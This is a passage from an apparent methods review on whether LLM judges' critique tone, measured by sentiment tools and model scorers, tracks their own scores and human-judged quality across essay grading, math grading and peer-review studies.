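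The classifier was much worse at naming the emotion. It chose the right category for 82.5% of stories that contained emotion words, but for only 5.2% of those that didn't, below the 14.3% expected from guessing among its seven categories. Those categories don't match Keeman's eight emotions exactly, but the size of the drop suggests the classifier also relied heavily on explicit emotion words.

A classifier trained on film reviews or tweets may also misread "commit" and "error" as a word list does, and the reason is harder to find because there is no list to inspect. SiEBERT, a widely used classifier, labels English text as only positive or negative, so it has to give even a neutrally worded list of faults one of those labels.

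### Scoring aimed at the work

Another approach measures how positive a text is about a named target. For a critique, choosing the essay as the target should keep the essay's topic and the student's effort out of the score. Word lists can't do this on their own, so researchers usually give the task to a language model.

Chetvergov, Evseev and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*, had a model score 15,626 short evaluations of people, countries, religions and other targets. It scored each text once as a whole and once for its attitude toward the target, on three scales from 0 to 1: valence (positive or negative), arousal (calm or agitated) and dominance (powerless or powerful). The two scores differed by an average of 0.095 on valence and 0.170 on dominance. Naming the target therefore made a fairly small difference to valence on average. It would probably matter more in critiques of emotional essays,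 where the topic and the verdict often have opposite tones.

In the same study, valence scores from NRC-VAD, a different word list from VADER, correlated with the main model scorer's at about 0.60, while two model scorers correlated with each other at 0.95. The gap overstates the weakness of word lists, because the models scored attitude toward the target and NRC-VAD scored the whole text.

Agreement between two models doesn't prove that either is right, so Chetvergov and colleagues had people rate texts about 325 targets, with four annotations for each. The main model's valence scores correlated with the human averages at 0.944, which is strong evidence for targeted scoring of valence. They didn't check the whole-text scores against human ratings.

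Results on the other two scales, arousal and dominance, can depend heavily on the choice of scorer. The two scorers correlated at only 0.418 on arousal and 0.573 on dominance. The main scorer found marked arousal or dominance in about 41% of texts with near-neutral valence, but the share fell below 1% when the second scorer had to agree.

### Language models as scorers

A language model can follow negation across a sentence, separate a quotation from the critic's own words and recognise that "error" is a technical term. In the students' survey, GPT-4o's ratings of whole answers had a correlation of 0.97 with the annotators' average, about as high as the annotators' correlations with one another (0.92 to 0.96). It correctly classified 94% of the answers as positive, neutral or negative, compared with the 76% it would have got right by calling every answer positive.

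Weitl-Harms and Hastings also report that VADER and Twitter-RoBERTa produced no statistically significant results, but this refers to a test of whether a tool's average score matched the human average. VADER still ranked the answers fairly well. Its correlation of 0.78 across 50 answers is far above what chance would produce.

The human-robot study is a useful warning about model scorers. Twenty-five older adults talked to a robot and then rated the conversation. Lockwood and colleagues asked five language models to estimate those ratings from the transcripts, and also ran VADER on them as a preliminary comparison:

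| What people reported | VADER | Five language models |
|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 0.67 | 0.46 to 0.72 |
| Satisfaction | 0.56 | 0.18 to 0.65 |
| Interest | 0.33 | 0.34 to 0.67 |
| Comfort | -0.27 | -0.67 to -0.44 |

VADER did about as well as the better models on enjoyment. Lockwood and colleagues say it failed on interest, where its correlation wasn't statistically significant, but the weakest model's correlation with interest was almost identical. With only 25 conversations, the 95% intervals (roughly 0.37 to 0.84 for enjoyment and -0.07 to 0.64 for interest) are too wide to establish that VADER tracked one better than the other.

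The comfort ratings are more worrying, because all five models tended to give higher ratings to the people who felt less comfortable. The models were also consistent when they repeated the task, so neither a second run nor a vote among the five would have exposed the error. The finding rests on a single questionnaire item about whether the conversation felt strange, but the models made the same error on artificial conversations written in English. Several people had both enjoyed talking to the robot and found it strange, and the models apparently rated their curiosity as comfort.

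Something similar could happen when one model scores another's critiques. If both have learned to treat a certain polite phrase as neutral, the score won't reflect that human readers find it cold. A scorer from the same family as the judge may also give higher scores to writing in its own style. Chetvergov and colleagues reduced that risk by having a Gemma model score the Qwen model's texts and a Qwen model score Gemma's.

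A more basic danger is that a model asked to rate tone may rate the verdict instead. It may label a warm critique negative because the statement "the theorem does not follow" expresses a negative stance. Measured tone would then correlate with the critique's score even if every critique were equally friendly. Researchers can remove explicit marks such as "2 out of 10" before rating and ask for separate ratings of tone and stance, but they still need to check whether the model rated tone separately from stance.

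### Checking the tool by hand

The minimum check for any of these tools is to compare its scores with human ratings of a sample of critiques from the same judge models, prompts and subjects as the main study. The sample should include high, middling and low verdicts. At least two people should rate the tone of each critique without seeing the verdict or the tool's score. A separate rating of stance can show whether the tool is measuring tone or stance.

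A tool can't sensibly be tested against labels that people disagree on, so agreement between the raters has to be checked first. In the study that supplied Jongeling and colleagues' comments, four people labelled 392 of them, and only 265 had consistent labels. Leaving out the disputed comments makes a tool look better than it will be on the full set.

Checking a tool against human ratings takes more than 25 critiques, but the sample needn't be huge. If the correlation is 0.7 in a sample of 25, the 95% interval runs from about 0.42 to 0.86. With 100 critiques it runs from 0.58 to 0.79, and with 200, from 0.62 to 0.76. Researchers should also calculate the correlation within each subject and judge model, since differences between groups can produce a good overall correlation. Reading the 20 worst mismatches will usually reveal problems like quotations or curly apostrophes faster than any statistic.

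Another option is to keep only the critiques that two tools agree on. When Jongeling and colleagues did this with their two best tools, kappa against the human labels rose to 0.65, but only 138 of the 262 comments remained. The discarded critiques are probably the mixed and politely worded ones, which are often the most interesting.

The result of the hand check also affects how to read later correlations between tone and verdict. If a tool's errors are unrelated to the verdicts, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the tool's correlation with human ratings of tone. With a tool that reaches 0.74, as VADER did in Sheng and colleagues' sample, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as about 0.37. A weak correlation could therefore mean that the judge model's tone has little relation to its scores, or that the tool measures tone poorly.

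## Whether tone follows the model's own score

If a judge model writes more warmly about essays it marks higher, readers can learn something about the marks from the wording alone. Kundu and Barbosa tested this premise in September 2024. Newer models have since replaced the ones they used (GPT-3.5 and Llama 2), and current judge models may well behave differently. Their study is still useful because it reports enough correlations to separate how tone relates to the model's score from how it relates to human grades.

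### The essay study

Kundu and Barbosa took their essays from the Automated Student Assessment Prize, a public collection of about 13,000 essays by students in grades 7 to 10, each marked by two or three people. They used two of its eight tasks. For one, eighth-graders wrote 1,783 letters to a newspaper about the effects of computers, and each rater gave a single mark from 1 to 6. For the other, seventh-graders wrote 1,569 pieces about patience. Raters marked ideas, organisation, style and conventions (such as spelling and grammar) separately, for a total that nominally runs from 0 to 15.

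The researchers prompted each model with the students' question, the essay and the marking guide the human raters had used, and asked for a mark followed by an explanation. They ran VADER on every complete explanation and correlated the compound scores with the marks. An appendix repeats the analysis with Llama 3, a newer model.

| Model and essay topic | Tone and model's own score | Tone and first human rater's score | Model's score and first human rater's score |
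|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, computers | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| ChatGPT, patience | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Llama 2, computers | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.59 |
| Llama 2, patience | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3, computers | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3, patience | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.49 |

Tone followed the model's own score. The weakest of these correlations, ChatGPT's 0.24, has a 95% interval of 0.20 to 0.29, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tone of each model's critiques correlated less with the other model's scores. The correlations were 0.14 and 0.08 for ChatGPT's critiques with Llama 2's scores, and 0.24 and 0.13 for Llama 2's critiques with ChatGPT's scores.

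But these correlations don't help much in guessing a mark. Someone who guessed Llama 2's average mark for every essay about computers would typically be off by 0.66 points. Using the tone of each critique would reduce that error to about 0.56. For ChatGPT, the typical error would fall from 0.56 to 0.53.

The length of ChatGPT's critiques predicted its scores better than their tone did. ChatGPT wrote more about the essays it marked higher, with a correlation between length and score of 0.45 for the essays about computers and 0.30 for those about patience. For Llama 3, length did about as well as tone (0.47 and 0.46), and tone was clearly better only for Llama 2. The two measures overlap, because longer critiques tend to get more extreme compound scores.

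The marking guide is another likely source of the correlation. Its entry for a 1 includes "awkward and fragmented" and "difficult to read", while its entry for a 6 includes "strong organization" and "thoughtful". VADER rates "difficult" as negative and "strong" as positive. A model that gives a mark and then paraphrases the guide's entry for that mark will produce a correlation between tone and score, even if it has no tendency to write harshly about weak essays. ChatGPT's critique of the essay that opens "People are probly on the computers" followed the guide in this way. Repeating the test with a neutrally worded guide would show how much of the correlation depends on the guide's wording.

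### What tone adds once the score is known

A teacher who can see both the model's mark and its critique may hope that the tone adds information, for example by separating a strong 2 from a weak 2. That would have been especially useful with ChatGPT, whose marks for the essays about computers had a median of 2 and a standard deviation of only 0.56.

Kundu and Barbosa published enough correlations to test whether tone follows the model's own score, though they didn't run the test themselves. If tone is related to the human score only through the model's score, the correlation between tone and the human score should be roughly the product of their correlations with the model's score. For Llama 2 on the essays about computers, that product is 0.54 × 0.59 = 0.32. The observed correlation was 0.30, so the model's score accounts for all of the relation between tone and the human score.

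A partial correlation makes this more exact. It amounts to predicting tone from the model's score with a straight line, predicting the human score from the model's score in the same way, and correlating the two sets of errors. With T for tone, H for the human score and M for the model's score, the formula is

r(T, H given M) = [r(T, H) − r(T, M) × r(M, H)] / √{[1 − r(T, M)²] × [1 − r(M, H)²]}

For Llama 2 and the essays about computers, the numerator is 0.30 - 0.3186 = -0.0186 and the denominator is about 0.68, which gives -0.03. Swapping tone and the model's score in the formula shows how much the score adds once the tone is known.

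| Model and essay topic | Tone and human score, given the model's score | Model's score and human score, given tone |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, computers | -0.02 | 0.22 |
| ChatGPT, patience | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| Llama 2, computers | -0.03 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2, patience | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3, computers | -0.03 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3, patience | 0.06 | 0.42 |

Tone added almost nothing to the model's score as a predictor of the human scores. The largest partial correlation, 0.09, is probably not due to chance, since its 95% interval with 1,569 essays runs from about 0.04 to 0.14, but tone still accounts for less than 1% of the variation in human scores that the model's score leaves unexplained. Using the second human rater's scores gives similar results, from -0.04 to 0.07. The model's score kept most of its correlation with the human scores when tone was held fixed.

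The partial correlations could be off by up to about 0.02 because the published correlations are rounded to two decimals. The method also removes only straight-line relationships. Llama 2's critiques of the essays about computers had an average compound score of nearly 0.8, where VADER's scale has started to flatten, so a straight line may fit these scores badly.

Among the essays about patience, ChatGPT gave 19 an out-of-range mark on at least one trait, and Llama 2 did so for 16. One of Llama 2's totals was 26 on a scale that ends at 15, almost nine standard deviations above its average. A few marks like that can weaken the correlation between the model's score and the human score, which makes tone look more informative than it is. That may explain part of the 0.09, but it explains Llama 3's 0.06 less convincingly because that model gave only four out-of-range marks.

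VADER's errors probably aren't hiding a large contribution from tone. If its scores correlated at 0.7 with the true tone of these critiques, and its errors were unrelated to both sets of marks, correcting for the errors would change the four values for ChatGPT and Llama 2 to about -0.03, 0.01, -0.05 and 0.15. Only the last, which is still small, would be of any practical interest.

ChatGPT's narrow range of marks is a better explanation for its weak correlations between tone and score, because a correlation tends to shrink when one of the quantities hardly varies. The standard correction estimates what ChatGPT's correlations would have been if its marks had been as spread out as Llama 2's. It raises 0.33 to about 0.38 and 0.24 to about 0.34, still well below Llama 2's 0.54 and 0.50, so the narrow range explains only part of the difference between the models.

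### When tone and score move apart

The study also contains evidence that tone can change without the score. Kundu and Barbosa used a program to sort the critiques by whether they mentioned language mistakes and whether they stressed them with a word such as "several" or "numerous". These are ChatGPT's averages for the essays about computers:

| Critique | Average score | Average tone |
|---|---|---|
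| No mention of spelling mistakes | 1.91 | -0.21 |
| Spelling mistakes mentioned | 1.91 | -0.43 |
| Spelling mistakes stressed | 1.78 | -0.49 |
| No mention of grammar mistakes | 1.89 | -0.17 |
| Grammar mistakes mentioned | 1.99 | -0.35 |
| Grammar mistakes stressed | 1.85 | -0.43 |

Critiques that mentioned spelling mistakes without stressing them were twice as negative in tone as those that didn't mention them, but the average score was the same. Critiques that mentioned grammar mistakes were also more negative in tone but came with slightly higher scores, and both differences were statistically significant.

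This is probably because VADER counts words such as "mistake" and "error" as negative, whether or not the mistakes lowered the student's mark. Llama 2 did not show this pattern for the same essays. Its critiques that mentioned spelling mistakes without stressing them were slightly more positive than average, and its marks for those essays were also slightly higher.

The average tone of a model's critiques is also a poor guide to how severely it marks. Kundu and Barbosa inferred tone from the correlations, which ignore the averages, but weighting their published group averages by the number of critiques in each group gives the overall figures:

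| Model and essay topic | Average score | Average tone | Correlation of tone and score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, computers | 1.90 | -0.25 | 0.33 |
| Llama 3, computers | 2.55 | +0.29 | 0.49 |
| Llama 2, computers | 3.62 | +0.78 | 0.54 |
| ChatGPT, patience | 2.07 | -0.61 | 0.24 |
| Llama 2, patience | 2.66 | -0.40 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3, patience | 6.05 | -0.40 | 0.48 |

On the essays about computers, the models that gave higher marks wrote more positive critiques. But on the essays about patience, Llama 3's average mark was more than twice Llama 2's, yet their critiques were equally negative. Judged by tone alone, the two models would have seemed equally severe.

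Kundu and Barbosa suggest that ChatGPT's negative tone might come from language models' tendency to produce toxic content. The low marks it gave and the marking guide's vocabulary are simpler explanations. The critique they print for an essay with a mark of 1 is blunt, but most readers wouldn't call any of it toxic.

### Critiques that support a wrong verdict

A critique can match its verdict in tone, but it can also support the verdict with arguments, whatever its tone. Several studies from 2026 measure this support more directly than sentiment scores can.

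When the verdict is a choice between two answers, measuring the argument is essential, because the tone of the whole critique can't show which answer won. VADER gives the same score to "Response A is excellent, while Response B is terrible" and "Response A is terrible, while Response B is excellent", since they contain the same rated words.

The *PRIMEAPE* benchmark contains 2,205 such comparisons in seven languages. Human annotators chose the better response or called a tie on five criteria (relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality) and gave reasons. Twelve judge models did the same, writing a sentence or two before each verdict. A program then inferred a verdict from each critique.

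The implied verdict matched the judge model's own verdict in 60% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. These figures give equal weight to the three possible verdicts, so random guessing would score about 33%. For critiques written by human annotators, the program's implied verdict matched the annotator's verdict 83% of the time, which suggests that many of the mismatches were the program's errors.

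When a judge model's verdict disagreed with the human preference, the program still found that 65.8% of its critiques supported that verdict. Some of these critiques may simply have announced which response was better, so the researchers masked such statements and ran the program again. On wrong verdicts, 59.0% of the critiques still implied the judge model's choice, and 22.5% implied the human one.

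Human readers found an even closer match between critique and verdict. They read 390 of the judge models' critiques in English, Norwegian and Urdu, without seeing the question or the two responses, and said which verdict each critique supported. When the judge model's verdict was wrong, readers identified that verdict from 87% of the critiques and thought only 2% supported the correct one. In most of the other cases they couldn't tell. When the verdict was correct, they identified it from 85% of the critiques, so critiques were no less consistent with the verdict when the judge model was wrong.

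"Wrong" is a slightly strong word here. Each human preference came from one annotator and was later reviewed by someone else, and people can reasonably disagree about which response sounds more natural. This makes it less certain how often the judge models were mistaken, but it doesn't affect the finding that their critiques supported whatever verdict they gave.

A critique whose tone matches its score reveals the model's verdict, but doesn't show that the verdict is right. The critique may also be unfaithful, since it can contain good arguments for a verdict without describing what produced it. Kundu and Barbosa describe the match between tone and score in Llama 2's critiques as evidence of "consistency and reliability", but it is evidence only of consistency, because the score itself may be wrong.

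The reasons in a critique may be more useful than its tone for spotting mistakes. In *PRIMEAPE*, critiques of wrong verdicts covered less of the human annotators' reasoning than critiques of correct ones, with average scores of 21 to 23 out of 100 compared with 36 to 39. But this comparison requires a trustworthy human explanation of the same case, and anyone who has that already knows the human verdict. *PRIMEAPE* also checked only the implied verdicts against human ratings, not the coverage scores.

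### Whether the verdict or the critique comes first

How well a critique matches its verdict may depend on which the judge model writes first. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the order matters.

Two judge models, a small one from the Qwen family and the larger GPT-OSS-20B, checked medical and scientific answers against specific criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular side effect. A stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then acted as an auditor. It received the answer, the criterion, the critique and the verdict, and assessed whether the critique supported the verdict. The two judge models, two models that wrote the answers and two subjects combined to make eight settings.

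Critiques were more consistent with their verdicts in seven of the eight settings when the verdict came first. Of the three arrangements tested, one of which had no critique, putting the verdict first also gave the highest accuracy in five settings. This was partly because it made the judge models more likely to decide that an answer met a criterion, so they correctly passed more answers but also wrongly passed more.

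This matters for the essay study because its prompt also asked for the mark first. If order affects tone as it affects content, the correlations of 0.24 to 0.54 may be higher than they would have been with the critique first. This is a guess, because Zhang and colleagues measured whether critiques supported their verdicts, not their tone.

In seven of the eight settings, critiques were more consistent with a true-or-false verdict than with a rating from 0 to 10. This is expected, because a paragraph that mentions one real strength and one real gap can clearly support "false" but can't easily show why an answer deserves a 6 rather than a 7. Assessing all the criteria at once made the small model's critiques much less consistent, but had mixed effects on the larger model's.

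More consistent critiques didn't always come with more useful verdicts. Zhang and colleagues also used the verdicts to train other models, rewarding answers that the judge model approved of. Models trained on ratings did better than models trained on true-or-false verdicts in 10 of 16 comparisons, even though the critiques that came with ratings were less consistent.

The auditor, GPT-OSS-120B, had access to the answer, so it may sometimes have marked a critique as inconsistent because it disagreed with the verdict. It was also one of the three models whose majority vote defined the correct verdicts, so its mistakes could affect both the consistency and the accuracy results. *PRIMEAPE* avoids the first problem by using human readers who see only the critique.

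### How many points a mistake should cost

A critique can be accurate and broadly consistent while its numerical score is far off. Listing two mistakes in a proof rules out full marks but doesn't determine how many points to deduct.

In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied marks of this kind with more recent models. They collected 224 answers that high-school students wrote in real exams, on topics such as trigonometry and derivatives, and had experts mark every step. They then gave four judge models the problem, a reference solution with a marking scheme, and the student's answer. They asked the models to analyse the steps and identify the correct ones before giving a score.

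| Judge model | Same score as the expert | Off by 2 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 48.7% |

Vague marking rules can't explain errors this large. A second person who marked 50 of the answers gave the same score as the expert on 82% of them and never differed by 2 points or more.

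The judge models did better on 224 solutions that other language models wrote while imitating students than on real answers. Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 points on 12.8% of the imitations, less than half its rate on real answers. DeepSeek-V3.2's rate fell only from 48.7% to 43.4%. Testing on imitation student work can therefore make a judge model look much more dependable than it would be in a school.

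Mao and colleagues also sorted the 64 real answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least 2 points. In 26, the model and the experts disagreed about how serious an error was. The model often gave partial credit for the steps after a calculation error, although those steps lacked the logic it was rewarding. Another 20 involved gaps in the argument, such as a missing condition, which the experts penalised more heavily than the model did. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting.

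Some of these scores may have come with critiques that correctly named the main error but took off too few points. The counts don't show how often this happened, because they classify the disagreements over marks, not the content of the critiques. An audit of consistency would probably miss such cases, because a comment like "The student never checks that the discriminant is positive" is a reasonable explanation for losing one point or four, and it sounds equally neutral with either score.

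## Whether tone follows the quality of the work

In Kundu and Barbosa's essay study, tone was only weakly related to human grades, but the models' scores weren't very accurate either. Models whose scores agree closely with expert grades make a fairer test of premise 3, because there is an accurate judgement for their tone to reflect.

### Answers to computing questions

Zhao and colleagues studied models whose marks correlated with an instructor's at about 0.8. They used JorGPT, a public collection of 3,041 answers that 79 students at a Spanish university gave to 50 open-ended questions on topics such as software testing and databases. The instructor gave each answer a whole-number grade from 0 to 10 and wrote a comment. Three commercial models, from DeepSeek, Qwen and Google, received the question, the student's answer and the instructor's ideal answer, but not the grade. Each returned several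 sub-scores, a total and a short comment.

Zhao and colleagues ran VADER on all the comments and searched them for typical phrases of praise, correction and advice. The ranges below cover the three models.

| | Instructor, all answers | Models, all answers | Instructor, grades 0 to 2 | Models, grades 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compound score | 0.14 | 0.37 to 0.40 | -0.07 | 0.17 to 0.26 |
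| Comments with praise | 63.7% | 78.1% to 87.1% | 22.6% | 47% to 57% |
| Comments that flag a misconception | 15.0% | 4.8% to 7.4% | 31.5% | 5% to 7% |
| Comments with a suggestion | 15.8% | 74.6% to 92.0% | 3.3% | 60% to 77% |

About half of the models' comments on the worst answers included praise, and the average tone of the comments on those answers was positive. The instructor's tone was slightly negative for the same answers and rose steadily to 0.45 for answers with grades of 8 to 10. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models' tone is "uniformly positive regardless of response quality" and varies little with the grade.

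The models' comments were clearly positive, but less clearly uniform in tone. Their average tone was 0.11 to 0.23 lower for the worst answers than for all answers. The instructor's was 0.21 lower, so at least one of the models may have changed its tone about as much as the instructor did. The models also praised the worst answers much less often than answers in general. They differed from the instructor most clearly in overall warmth, since even their comments on failing answers were warmer than the instructor's average comment.

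The difference in misconceptions is harder to explain away. The instructor flagged misconceptions twice as often in the worst answers as in answers overall, while the models flagged them at about the same rate in both. A student who had misunderstood the question would usually learn from a model's feedback what the answer was missing, but not that its underlying idea was wrong.

Several features of the study affect the comparison of tone:

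- The instructor's comments averaged 59 words and the models' 23 to 28, and VADER tends to give longer texts more extreme scores. If a 25-word comment has a sum of 1, it scores 0.25, and a comment 2.3 times as long with the same mixture of words scores 0.51. Length therefore exaggerates the instructor's range of tone, though it can't explain why the models' average for the worst answers was above zero.
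- VADER counts "improve" as a positive word. Most of the models' comments on weak answers contained a suggestion and almost none of the instructor's did, so some of the models' apparent warmth may just be advice.
- The collection contains Spanish originals and English translations. VADER's word list is English, and the search phrases (such as "you cover") are English too, which suggests that the scores come from translations. Zhao and colleagues don't say so, and translation could have softened or sharpened either side.
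- Each answer has only one human grade, so there is no way to know how closely a second instructor would have agreed with it.

The study compares both the instructor's tone and the models' tone with the instructor's grades. A like-for-like comparison would set each model's tone against that model's own score, but Zhao and colleagues don't report that correlation. Reporting it probably wouldn't change the findings completely. If a model's tone followed its own score as closely as the instructor's tone followed the grades, and was related to the grades only through that score, its correlation with the grades would be about 80% of the instructor's, a modest loss. Anyone could settle the matter by calculating the missing correlation from the public data.

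### Test questions and a very small model

A critique can also contain useful information about quality when its tone and the model's verdict do not. Maeda and Lu (2026), in *Automated item evaluation*, studied 52,759 English and mathematics questions written for American state tests in grades 3 to 11. The testing programme had permanently rejected 34% of them, for reasons ranging from confusing wording to poor statistics in trials with students. Maeda and Lu wanted to predict the rejections from the questions' text.

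They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small language model, to write a two-sentence critique of each question. They then trained one classifier on the questions, another on the critiques, and a third that combined the two. They also asked Qwen3-0.6B directly whether to accept or reject each question. The results are areas under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen rejected question gets a higher predicted risk of rejection than a randomly chosen accepted one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.50.

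| Basis for the prediction | All questions | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model's own verdict | 0.50 | not reported | not reported |
| Critique only | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Question only | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| Question and critique | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The small model's verdicts were worthless, yet a classifier that read its critiques did nearly as well as one that read the questions. To test whether tone was responsible, Maeda and Lu ran the sentiment model SiEBERT on the critiques and used the strength of its preference for "positive" or "negative" as a sentiment score. They then compared this score with how much adding the critique to the question changed the predicted risk of rejection. The rank correlation was -0.05 for English and -0.14 for mathematics. The strongest correlation, -0.18, was for mathematics questions that the programme had rejected.

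The negative sign makes sense, because a harsher critique should raise the risk of rejection. But even a correlation of -0.18 means that tone accounts for only about 3% of the variation in rank. This supports Maeda and Lu's description of sentiment as a minor characteristic of how the critiques affected the predictions.

It is less certain that the rest of the gain came from the critiques' opinions. The small model's prompt included each question's grade level and intended curriculum standard, while the question-only classifier received only the question's text. The critiques often mention grade and standard, so they may have passed this information to the classifier trained on them. They also describe the question itself, and a classifier can learn from those descriptions that certain kinds of question tend to fail, without using any of the criticism. Comparing the critiques with neutral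 summaries written from the same prompt would test whether the opinions contributed to the gain.

SiEBERT may also have measured tone badly. It gave a strongly positive score of 6.6 to a critique of a rejected fourth-grade question that opens with a complaint about ambiguity but ends with the statement that the question "meets criteria for clarity". A critique that calls an accepted seventh-grade question "a flawed structure" scored -6.0. Critiques that contradict themselves have no clear tone, and a larger judge model would probably write fewer of them. A better measure of tone might therefore give stronger correlations than these.

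The standard of quality also has limits. Some rejections were for reasons unrelated to the wording, such as corrupt data or expired copyright, so no critique of the text could predict them.

### How closely human reviewers' tone follows their scores

Flat tone in a judge model matters more if human critics' tone follows the quality of the work. The largest study of human reviewers, *Large-scale language analysis of peer review reports* (Buljan, Garcia-Costa and colleagues, 2020), analysed 472,449 reports for 61 journals with three sentiment tools, two based on word lists and one on machine learning. All three scored reports that recommended acceptance as the most positive, followed by those that recommended minor revisions, major revisions and rejection.

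That is good evidence for the human version of premise 2, but it doesn't bear directly on premise 3. Buljan and colleagues didn't examine the manuscripts, so they couldn't tell whether the reviewers were right. Individual reports can also overlap a great deal even when the averages fall in a consistent order.

The overlap is considerable in reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews and scores. In *Decoupling Scores and Text*, Wen (2026) used more than 30,000 submissions from 2021 to 2025 to compare how well review scores and review text predict acceptance. The best method based on scores was right 91% of the time for the 2025 papers. Predicting acceptance for every paper with an average score above 5.8 did almost as well. The best method based on text, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro read the sections on weaknesses, was right 81% of the time. Most other text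 methods were right 66% to 78% of the time, which is unimpressive because predicting rejection for every paper would have been right about 68%.

Wen attributes the gap to politeness. Reviews of rejected papers contained more positive than negative words, and positive comments made up over 60% of the total on nearly every aspect of the papers. This fits the idea that reviewers soften bad news but doesn't establish that politeness is the main cause. The people who make the final decisions can see the scores and may rely on them, which would give scores an advantage even if every review were blunt.

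Among papers with middling scores, tone partly predicts acceptance. In *Reviewer Rating Variability and Confidence and Language Model Sentiment Prediction*, Sun and Kejriwal studied the 775 ICLR 2019 papers whose scores all lay between 4 and 7, of which the conference had accepted 246. Picking 246 papers at random would find about 78 of the accepted ones. A sentiment classifier found 137, and ranking by average score found 203. They had trained the classifier to tell reviews with very high scores from those with very low ones, so it probably used the reviewers' stance as well as their tone.

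In *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* (2025), Jung, Pyeon and colleagues looked at ICLR papers with average scores from 5 to 6. The conference accepted 35.4% of those with mostly positive comments and a similar share (32.6%) of those with mostly neutral comments, but only 18.8% of those with mostly negative comments. Some of this difference may come from the scores, because a paper averaging 5.9 is more likely to be accepted than one averaging 5.1.

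Reviewers also differ in how well their tone matches their opinions. *Aspect-based Sentiment Analysis of Scientific Reviews* (2020) found that when a reviewer's score disagreed with the final recommendation, the review's sentiment was less closely related to that score. It may therefore be harder to infer a reviewer's opinion from the wording of an outlying review.

*ChatGPT identifies gender disparities in scientific peer review* had ChatGPT rate 572 human reviews separately for how favourable and how polite they were. A curve fitted to the two ratings explained 60% of the variance, so favourable reviews were usually more polite, but much of the variation in politeness was unrelated to favourability. ChatGPT supplied both ratings, so some of the agreement may come from how it scores reviews rather than how the reviewers wrote them.

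*Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) reports that review scores rise with the length of the strengths section and fall with the length of the weaknesses section. An author could check these lengths without a sentiment tool.

### Peer reviews written by models

Research on model-written peer reviews has mostly measured scores and content, not tone, but the results still suggest a limit on how closely tone could follow quality. If a review lists nearly the same strengths and weaknesses for a good paper as for a bad one, its tone probably won't change much either.

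Li, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation*, sorted 1,683 papers from ICLR and another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS, into good, borderline and weak. They had five models review each paper and counted the scientific terms in each section of the reviews, as a rough measure of how much the reviewer had to say. These are the averages for ICLR 2025:

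| Reviewer and section | Good papers | Borderline papers | Weak papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, strengths | 6.04 | 4.46 | 3.47 |
| Human, weaknesses | 9.12 | 11.20 | 13.68 |
| GPT-4o, strengths | 6.99 | 7.29 | 7.28 |
| GPT-4o, weaknesses | 3.70 | 3.87 | 3.91 |

For weak papers, the human reviewers used about four times as many terms for weaknesses as for strengths. GPT-4o used nearly twice as many terms for strengths as for weaknesses, whatever the paper's quality. The comparison favours the humans, because Li and colleagues sorted the papers by the human reviewers' scores and left out those on which the reviewers strongly disagreed. A reviewer who gave a low score would naturally write more about weaknesses. But that can't explain why GPT-4o's counts vary so little with quality.

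*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) avoids much of this problem by using one human review to estimate each paper's quality and the other human reviews to represent human opinion. Reviews written entirely by language models gave higher marks at every level of quality, and their marks for soundness, presentation and contribution barely rose as quality increased. If the tone of these reviews also varied little with quality, it would be consistent with their scores.

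Newer models are better at scoring papers. In Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez's study of 300 ICLR 2026 papers, all three models separated accepted papers from rejected ones. None distinguished papers chosen for a talk from those chosen for a poster, although human reviewers gave the talk papers a median score of 6.5 and the poster papers 5.33. Even if these models' tone followed their scores perfectly, an author couldn't use it to tell a very good paper from an acceptable one.

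*Beyond Imitation* (2026) comes closer to testing what a reader can learn from the text. A language model read reviews of papers from three conferences and guessed the papers' scores. Its guesses correlated with the real scores at 0.68 to 0.78 when it read human reviews, but at only 0.36, 0.17 and -0.01 when it read reviews from a system called LLM-Review.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to the system because the human reviews came from the same people who gave the scores. The guesser only had to recover each writer's own opinion from those reviews, while the system's reviews had to match other people's opinions, and reviewers often disagree. *Review Arcade* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.264 between human reviewers' scores for the same paper. At that level of agreement, one person's score would correlate at about 0.37 with the average of three others. The system's best result,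 0.36, is close to that, but 0.17 and -0.01 are clearly worse.

*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* counted reviews of ICLR papers that contained phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution". These appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. The models' prompt hadn't asked for a recommendation. An author can't tell whether a paper is good from praise that appears in 94% of a model's reviews. Such praise is more informative in the GPT model's reviews, where it is almost as rare as in human ones.

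Politeness can also stay the same while the verdict changes. Zancanaro, Giannopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *AI as a peer reviewer*, collected reviews of 40 manuscripts from a cardiology journal, half of them accepted and half rejected. Two editors rated the reviews without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 2, politeness averaged 1.76 for the model-written reviews and 1.66 for the human ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. The models recommended rejection in 41% of their reviews, so their politeness wasn't just a result of approving everything. Their recommendations matched the journal's decision for 67.5% of the manuscripts, compared with 71.9% for the majority of human reviewers.

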